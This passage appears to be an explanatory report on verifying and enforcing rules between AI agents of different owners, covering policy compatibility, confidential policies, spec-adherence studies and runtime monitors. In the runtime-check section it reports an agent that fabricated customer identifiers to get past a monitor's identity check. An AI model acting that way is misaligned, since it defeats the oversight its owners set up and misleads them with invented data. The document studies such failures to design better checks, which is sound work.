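Default-deny is the safer choice for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending out a patient's file, but it is less safe for obligations. Suppose a new law requires suppliers to warn buyers about contaminated batches, and S's policy allows it to send only quotes, confirmations and invoices. The law then requires S to send a warning that its policy forbids. The supplier could avoid this conflict by treating every obligation as permission to fulfil it, though someone would still have to work out which other steps the warning requires, such as looking up who bought the batch.

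### A courier joins the purchase

Now suppose S stops using its own vans and hires a courier company, whose agent is K. Three rules govern the handover:

- S gives a package to a courier only after the buyer has confirmed a delivery time.
- H confirms a time for a courier's delivery only after learning the van's registration number.
- K assigns a van only after the package has reached its depot.

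Any two of these agents can work together, but all three together deadlock because S waits for H, H waits for K, and K waits for S. H and S had no trouble while S used its own vans. S and K can serve any buyer that doesn't ask for a registration number, and H and K can deal with any supplier that sends packages to the depot straight away.

Comparing the agents in pairs can't reveal this, just as comparing S's three delivery rules in pairs could not reveal that no day satisfied them all. With C_K as the set of traces in which K breaks none of its rules, the checker has to test whether

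C_H ∩ C_S ∩ C_K ∩ T ≠ ∅

Robust compatibility becomes harder too, because each agent's strategy must now work against every combination of the other two agents' strategies. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers specify, verify and enforce safety rules for agents, notes that what a group of agents can jointly guarantee becomes undecidable if the agents remember everything they have observed but can't see one another's internal state. Agents with different owners are usually in that position. Agreeing on a maximum number of messages avoids the problem, because it leaves only finitely many strategies to try.

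The courier also weakens a guarantee that the hospital already had. S2 requires S to delete the receiving pharmacist's name after 30 days, but K also gets the name, and S2 doesn't bind K. If the hospital relied on that deletion, it has to check K's rules on storing data before S passes the name on.

Agreement among three agents can be difficult even when their rules don't conflict. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, an August 2026 study of negotiation over the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), Albayaydh and Zhao asked three agents to divide five tasks among themselves. The agents agreed in only one of 24 trials, while pairs of agents dividing two goods agreed in at least 90% of trials. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the third agent, because all three had to accept exactly the same division within six rounds, using a strict message format. Albayaydh and Zhao kept no transcripts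 of the three-party trials, so they could only infer from their code why agreement failed.

### Why trust does not pass along a chain

In Microsoft's proposal for calls between organisations, trust is non-transitive by default. If the hospital has an agreement with the supplier, and the supplier has one with the courier, the hospital still has no agreement with the courier, so H can't deal with K on that basis. Microsoft's reason is that the company in the middle should not be able to extend somebody else's trust on its own authority.

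Another reason is that H may be compatible with S, and S with K, even though the rules of H and K make any exchange between them impossible. If the hospital trusts S because a check found their rules compatible, it cannot infer from that check that its rules are compatible with K's.

Microsoft allows exceptions for large groups of organisations and for chains of agents working on one task. The hospital and the courier must both consent, the chain can have at most two links, and the less privileged of the two trust levels applies throughout. Microsoft acknowledges that without such exceptions, separate agreements for every pair don't scale to large open networks. Pairwise agreements also wouldn't have prevented the deadlock over the van, since all three pairs could have signed one in good faith.

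### Rules that change after the check

A change in one owner's rules can make an earlier verdict wrong. For weak compatibility, tightening a rule can only remove compliant traces, and loosening one can only add them. An owner with a verdict of "compatible" therefore needs a new check after the other owner tightens a rule, while an owner with a verdict of "incompatible" may want one after either owner loosens a rule.

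Microsoft's proposal treats tightening and loosening a policy differently for a similar reason. Each organisation publishes a file with the version number of its policy, and other organisations' agents may keep a copy for a set time, five minutes by default. When an organisation tightens its policy, it raises the minimum version it accepts. The next call from an agent with an older copy fails, and the agent must fetch the new file before trying again. When the organisation loosens its policy, it lets the old copies expire normally.

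If a rule has been tightened, an agent with an out-of-date copy might do something that is now forbidden, perhaps irreversibly. If the rule has been loosened, at worst the agent will wait a few minutes for something that is now allowed. Microsoft calls the first case a security problem and the second a usability problem.

This reasoning works for prohibitions but can fail for obligations. Suppose S must answer every request within a day, and H's strategy for buying paracetamol depends on that answer. If the supplier drops this duty, the change counts as a loosening because S has fewer restrictions. But H can no longer count on an answer within a day, so the agents may no longer be robustly compatible. The supplier should announce the removal of any duty that a partner relies on as urgently as it announces a new ban.

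A policy can also change halfway through a task. Under Microsoft's proposal, a call that has already begun may finish under the old policy, although the tool's owner may refuse to continue a long one. But a purchase consists of many calls. If H receives a quote at 10:00 and the supplier tightens its policy at 10:05, H's order at 10:06 falls under the new policy. H may have turned away other suppliers by then.

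The framework in Cui's draft has the same weakness. It limits trust between organisations to a fixed period, requires them to renew agents' credentials regularly, and lets any organisation revoke its trust at any time. Revoking trust protects the organisation that does it but can leave its partner with an unfinished transaction. The hospital and the supplier could agree to complete each purchase under the rules in force when it began, unless the law or an emergency requires otherwise. The checker should record which versions of the rules it compared, so that both owners can tell when its verdict is out of date.

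### Rules that owners keep confidential

So far, the checker has been able to read both rule sets, but many owners would refuse to share theirs. Voris, Ioannidis and colleagues give an example in *Performance Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Policy Reconciliation Protocols*. A mobile network prefers strong encryption but also allows unencrypted connections so that it can serve old phones. An attacker who learns this can ask for an unencrypted connection. Similarly, a supplier that learned the highest price H may pay would have little reason to charge less.

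The simplest solution is to disclose only part of the policy. The file in Microsoft's proposal may list the purposes for which a tool accepts data and the countries where it processes that data. H could use the file to rule out a supplier before sending anything. But the file has no field for a rule such as S1, which makes a quote depend on an earlier message.

*New Advances on Privacy-Preserving Policy Reconciliation* (Meyer, Wetzel and Ioannidis, 2010) describes cryptographic protocols that let two parties find an arrangement acceptable to both while keeping their policies private. Each party lists the arrangements it would accept, in order of preference, and the two then compare entries in encrypted form. A comparison reveals an entry to the other party only if that party also listed it.

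In the example from Voris and colleagues, three points go to a party's first choice, two to its second and one to its third:

| Encryption | Network's points | User's points | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (3DES) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Medium (DES) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

One protocol maximizes the sum of the two scores, which gives a three-way tie here. The other maximizes the lower of the two scores, which gives medium encryption. Each party learns the chosen arrangement and the round in which the protocol found it, but nothing else about the other's list.

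H and S could use this method to settle their difficulty over morphine. Suppose the hospital would send either no patient information or a coded number, and the supplier would accept either a name or a coded number. The protocol would return "coded number". If the hospital refused to send any patient information, both owners would learn that they had no acceptable option in common, without learning why.

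The two owners must first agree on a list of possible arrangements, and an arrangement that nobody thought of can't be chosen. Voris and colleagues leave open how the owners should agree on this list. In tests on computers of the mid-2000s, the protocols ran in reasonable time only with fewer than about 100 entries. The encryption keys in those tests were at most 512 bits long, which is too short to be secure today. A courier could also take part, because later work extended the approach to more than two parties without a trusted intermediary, according to the final report of a project funded by Germany's research foundation, DFG (2015).

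### Solving private formulas together

Matching lists of arrangements can't handle rules about the order of events unless the owners list whole traces, but a private solver could. The solver takes one formula from each owner and determines whether both can be true at once, without showing either formula to the other owner. If the formulas describe H's rules, S's rules and a delivery within 20 messages, the solver tests weak compatibility for exchanges of that length.

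Luo, Judson and colleagues (2022) built a private solver, described in *ppSAT*, for formulas made of yes-or-no facts. Ordinary solvers are fast because they choose each step based on what they find in the formula. A private solver can't do this freely, since its choices would reveal what the formula contains. In *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving SAT Solving*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the 2022 solver fails on formulas of practical size because it uses only the most basic method. They present a more advanced method that brings private solving closer to practical use.

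Even a perfect private solver's answers reveal something. The hospital could submit a formula that leaves out H1 and describes a purchase in which H doesn't name the patient. If the answer is "impossible", the hospital could try again with a purchase in which H does name the patient. If the answer changed to "possible", the hospital would learn S1. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of policies the supplier might have, so the owners should limit how many checks they run.

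Secrecy also makes a conflict harder to repair. An ordinary solver can identify the smallest group of rules that causes the deadlock, but reporting that group would disclose S1. The owners must then choose between disclosing a few rules and giving up the purchase.

### Proving facts without disclosing data

Sometimes only the data need to be secret, not the rule. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which an agent proves that a number satisfies a condition without revealing the number. In the main example, an agent that trades for a client proves that an order is below the client's limit. On one ordinary processor core, creating the proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0. Neither MCP nor A2A has a place for such proofs, so Gopalakrishna extended both protocols to carry them.

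H could use a proof like this to show that an order for morphine matches a valid prescription without identifying the patient. That might satisfy the purpose of S1, but S1 requires S to know who the patient is, so the supplier would still have to change the rule.

A proof also shows only that some number satisfies the condition, not that the number came from the hospital's records, so H could give a valid proof about an invented prescription. To fix this, Gopalakrishna proposes combining the proof with a certificate from secure hardware that identifies the program that read the data, but he has tested this only with a simulated certificate authority. The system must also refuse any covered action that arrives without a proof, because otherwise an agent could avoid the check by leaving the proof out.

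*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) outlines a more general version, in which an agent's action comes with a proof that the action satisfies a formal policy both sides have agreed on. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations.

Other methods keep both the data and the rule secret while the agents work. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes a protocol in which a monitor learns only whether a system has followed a rule, and the system never learns the rule. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) achieves a similar result by secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that reveal nothing separately. The supplier could monitor H this way without disclosing its policy. But H can't plan to obey a rule it doesn't know, so private monitoring would detect violations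 that an early comparison could have prevented.

### Rules that an agent declares but does not follow

A private solver can't verify that the formula it receives contains an owner's real rules. Even if it does, the owner's agent may not follow them. Researchers have measured the gap between models' behavior and the specifications their developers publish.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,360 test prompts based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave each developer's models the prompts based on that developer's document, then had a model from the same developer judge the answers. Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%.

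Some of the failures may not be real. Under one OpenAI rule, models should respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although this could have saved a life. Google's score is based on rules written in 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

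OpenAI's own tests show improvement since GPT-4o. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to test compliance with the company's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Some improvement was expected because OpenAI had revised the Model Spec since it trained the older models. The prompts were simple, everyday text conversations, and none tested a model using tools.

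Neither study gives the probability that S will break a rule during a purchase, because the prompts were not a sample of purchasing work and the specifications cover matters such as tone that have little to do with purchasing. But even a low error rate matters over a long task. If S followed its rules correctly at 98% of the steps where one applies, and its errors were independent, it would get through 20 such steps without a violation only 67% of the time.

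An owner can also change an agent's behaviour by replacing its model, even if its rules stay the same. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder's best strategy is to bid its true valuation. With both models they tested, the bidder with the highest valuation, 90, won every time. That bidder bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B. A hospital that checked only who won would not have noticed the difference.

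Chan suggests that developers report how far their models comply with each part of a specification, before and after release. He also suggests certificates from secure hardware to prove that a model is running with its published system prompt. Such a certificate would guard against unauthorised changes like the one that led xAI's Grok to make antisemitic comments in July 2025. The hospital could ask the supplier for the same proof about S. It would then know which instructions S had received, but not whether S would follow them.

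### What a runtime check adds

A runtime check deals with many of these problems because it examines each action as the agent proposes it. It can refuse anything unfamiliar, so it doesn't need a complete list of actions in advance, and it can use the latest version of the rules. Each owner can run its own check without showing its rules to anyone, and the check works whether the agent breaks a rule by accident or on purpose.

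Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. Checking a plan in advance requires a fixed workflow, but most agents decide what to do as they go. Advance checks can be effective when the workflow is fixed. One tool the survey describes can check workflows with up to 5,000 steps in under a second, and 55% of the 18 workflows it examined failed a rule on human approval.

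Runtime checks have the opposite limitation. They can't judge actions the agent hasn't generated yet, so their guarantees cover one step or a few. In one study in the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions in simulated customer-service work, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked a direct route, the agent often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check, then got stuck when the monitor blocked those too.

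Dantas and colleagues give this result their lowest rating for certainty. It comes from a single study of two open-weight models, and nobody has reproduced the figures. Other results suggest that much depends on what happens after an action is blocked. A system called Agent-C replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one instead of only refusing it. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

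Agent-C can help only if a permitted alternative exists. When H tries to buy morphine from S, none does, and a runtime check may discover this late. Suppose S also reserves scarce drugs for buyers who pay a deposit:

| Step | Result of the runtime check | Can H still get the morphine within the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| H asks S to reserve morphine | Allowed | No |
| S asks for a deposit | Allowed | No |
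| H pays the deposit | Allowed | No |
| H asks for a binding quote | Allowed | No |
| S asks which patient the drug is for | Allowed | No |
| H drafts a reply naming the patient | Blocked | No |

Every result in the middle column is correct, because none of the first five actions breaks a rule. But the purchase was impossible from the start, and the monitor doesn't block anything until after the hospital has paid the supplier.

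The monitor tests whether the trace so far, *t*, followed by the next action, *a*, breaks a rule. To prevent the deposit, it would have to test whether some continuation *u* exists such that

*t* · *a* · *u* ∈ C_H ∩ C_S ∩ T

where the dots join the pieces into one trace. That is the test for weak compatibility, started from the middle of the task. It requires the same information as a check before the task begins.

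ProbGuard, another monitor in the survey, instead learns from records of an agent's earlier runs and estimates how likely a violation is. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. H and S have no shared history the first time they meet, so a monitor of this kind would have little to learn from.

### Checking the messages in a negotiation

Albayaydh and Zhao tested a runtime check placed between two agents that were trying to divide two goods. Each agent valued a different good more highly, so the best division gave each one all of the good it preferred. Splitting both goods equally achieved only 75% of the possible benefit.

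The agents negotiated in three ways: in free conversation, with a fixed message format, or with that format and a program that checked every message before delivery. The program returned messages that broke the procedure, such as an offer made out of turn. It flagged merely suspicious ones but still delivered them. Each entry below covers 30 trials:

| Model | Method | Reached agreement | Mean efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
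|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The fixed format alone brought agreement to 100%. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed, so the format's advantage is smaller than it looks. The checks made the results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but had little effect on average efficiency.

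These checks concerned the negotiation's procedure, and neither agent had an owner's rules to obey. A similar program could make sure that H and S took turns and used valid quotes, but every message before their deadlock would pass.

### An agreed way to withdraw

An early check can prevent H from paying a deposit for morphine it can never receive, but it can't anticipate the roadworks or a new rule. If a rule changed five minutes ago, a runtime check can still stop H from breaking it, though it can't get the deposit back. The owners therefore have good reason to use both checks and to agree in advance on how either agent can withdraw. Airline tests by He, Desai and colleagues support combining the checks, since agents still broke rules when the system checked their plans but not their actions, although those tests involved single agents.

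Agent protocols already provide the messages for withdrawing. An A2A task can end as cancelled or rejected, and the format that Albayaydh and Zhao designed includes a message that rejects an offer and leaves the negotiation, with a code for the reason. But ending a task doesn't undo what the agents have already done. For a purchase, the hospital and the supplier might agree that:

- either agent may withdraw until the goods leave the warehouse, and the supplier will then refund any deposit;
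- each side will delete the other's data, except for records it has a duty to keep;
- the agent that withdraws will tell the courier;
- a pharmacist at the hospital will take over any urgent order.

An early check should also cover these terms. From every state the agents can reach within their rules, each agent should be able either to finish the task or to withdraw without the other's help. As in the medicine market, the checker must test separately whether a delivery is possible.

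The early check can then run again whenever something changes. Suppose H has paid a deposit for paracetamol when S announces that a courier, K, will make the delivery. The checker adds K's rules, starts from the current state and finds that the three agents will wait for one another indefinitely. H can withdraw and recover its deposit, or the owners can change one of the three rules while the package is still in the warehouse. If K's owner won't disclose K's rules, the checker can't rule out a deadlock, and the hospital has to decide whether to take the risk while H can still recover its deposit.

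If H could withdraw freely, it could reserve paracetamol from ten suppliers, buy from one and withdraw from the other nine, which would by then have turned away other buyers. A time limit or a small fee would discourage this. The two sides may also disagree about who withdrew and when. Under Microsoft's proposal, each organisation keeps a signed record of every call, and each record contains a digital fingerprint of the other side's. An auditor could use these records to establish the order of events without relying on either organisation's word.

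No agreement can make S forget a patient's name, so the agents should leave any irreversible step until every other condition for the purchase has been met. If the hospital did relax H1 for morphine, H should first confirm the price, the stock and the delivery time, and name the patient only when the binding quote is all that is missing.
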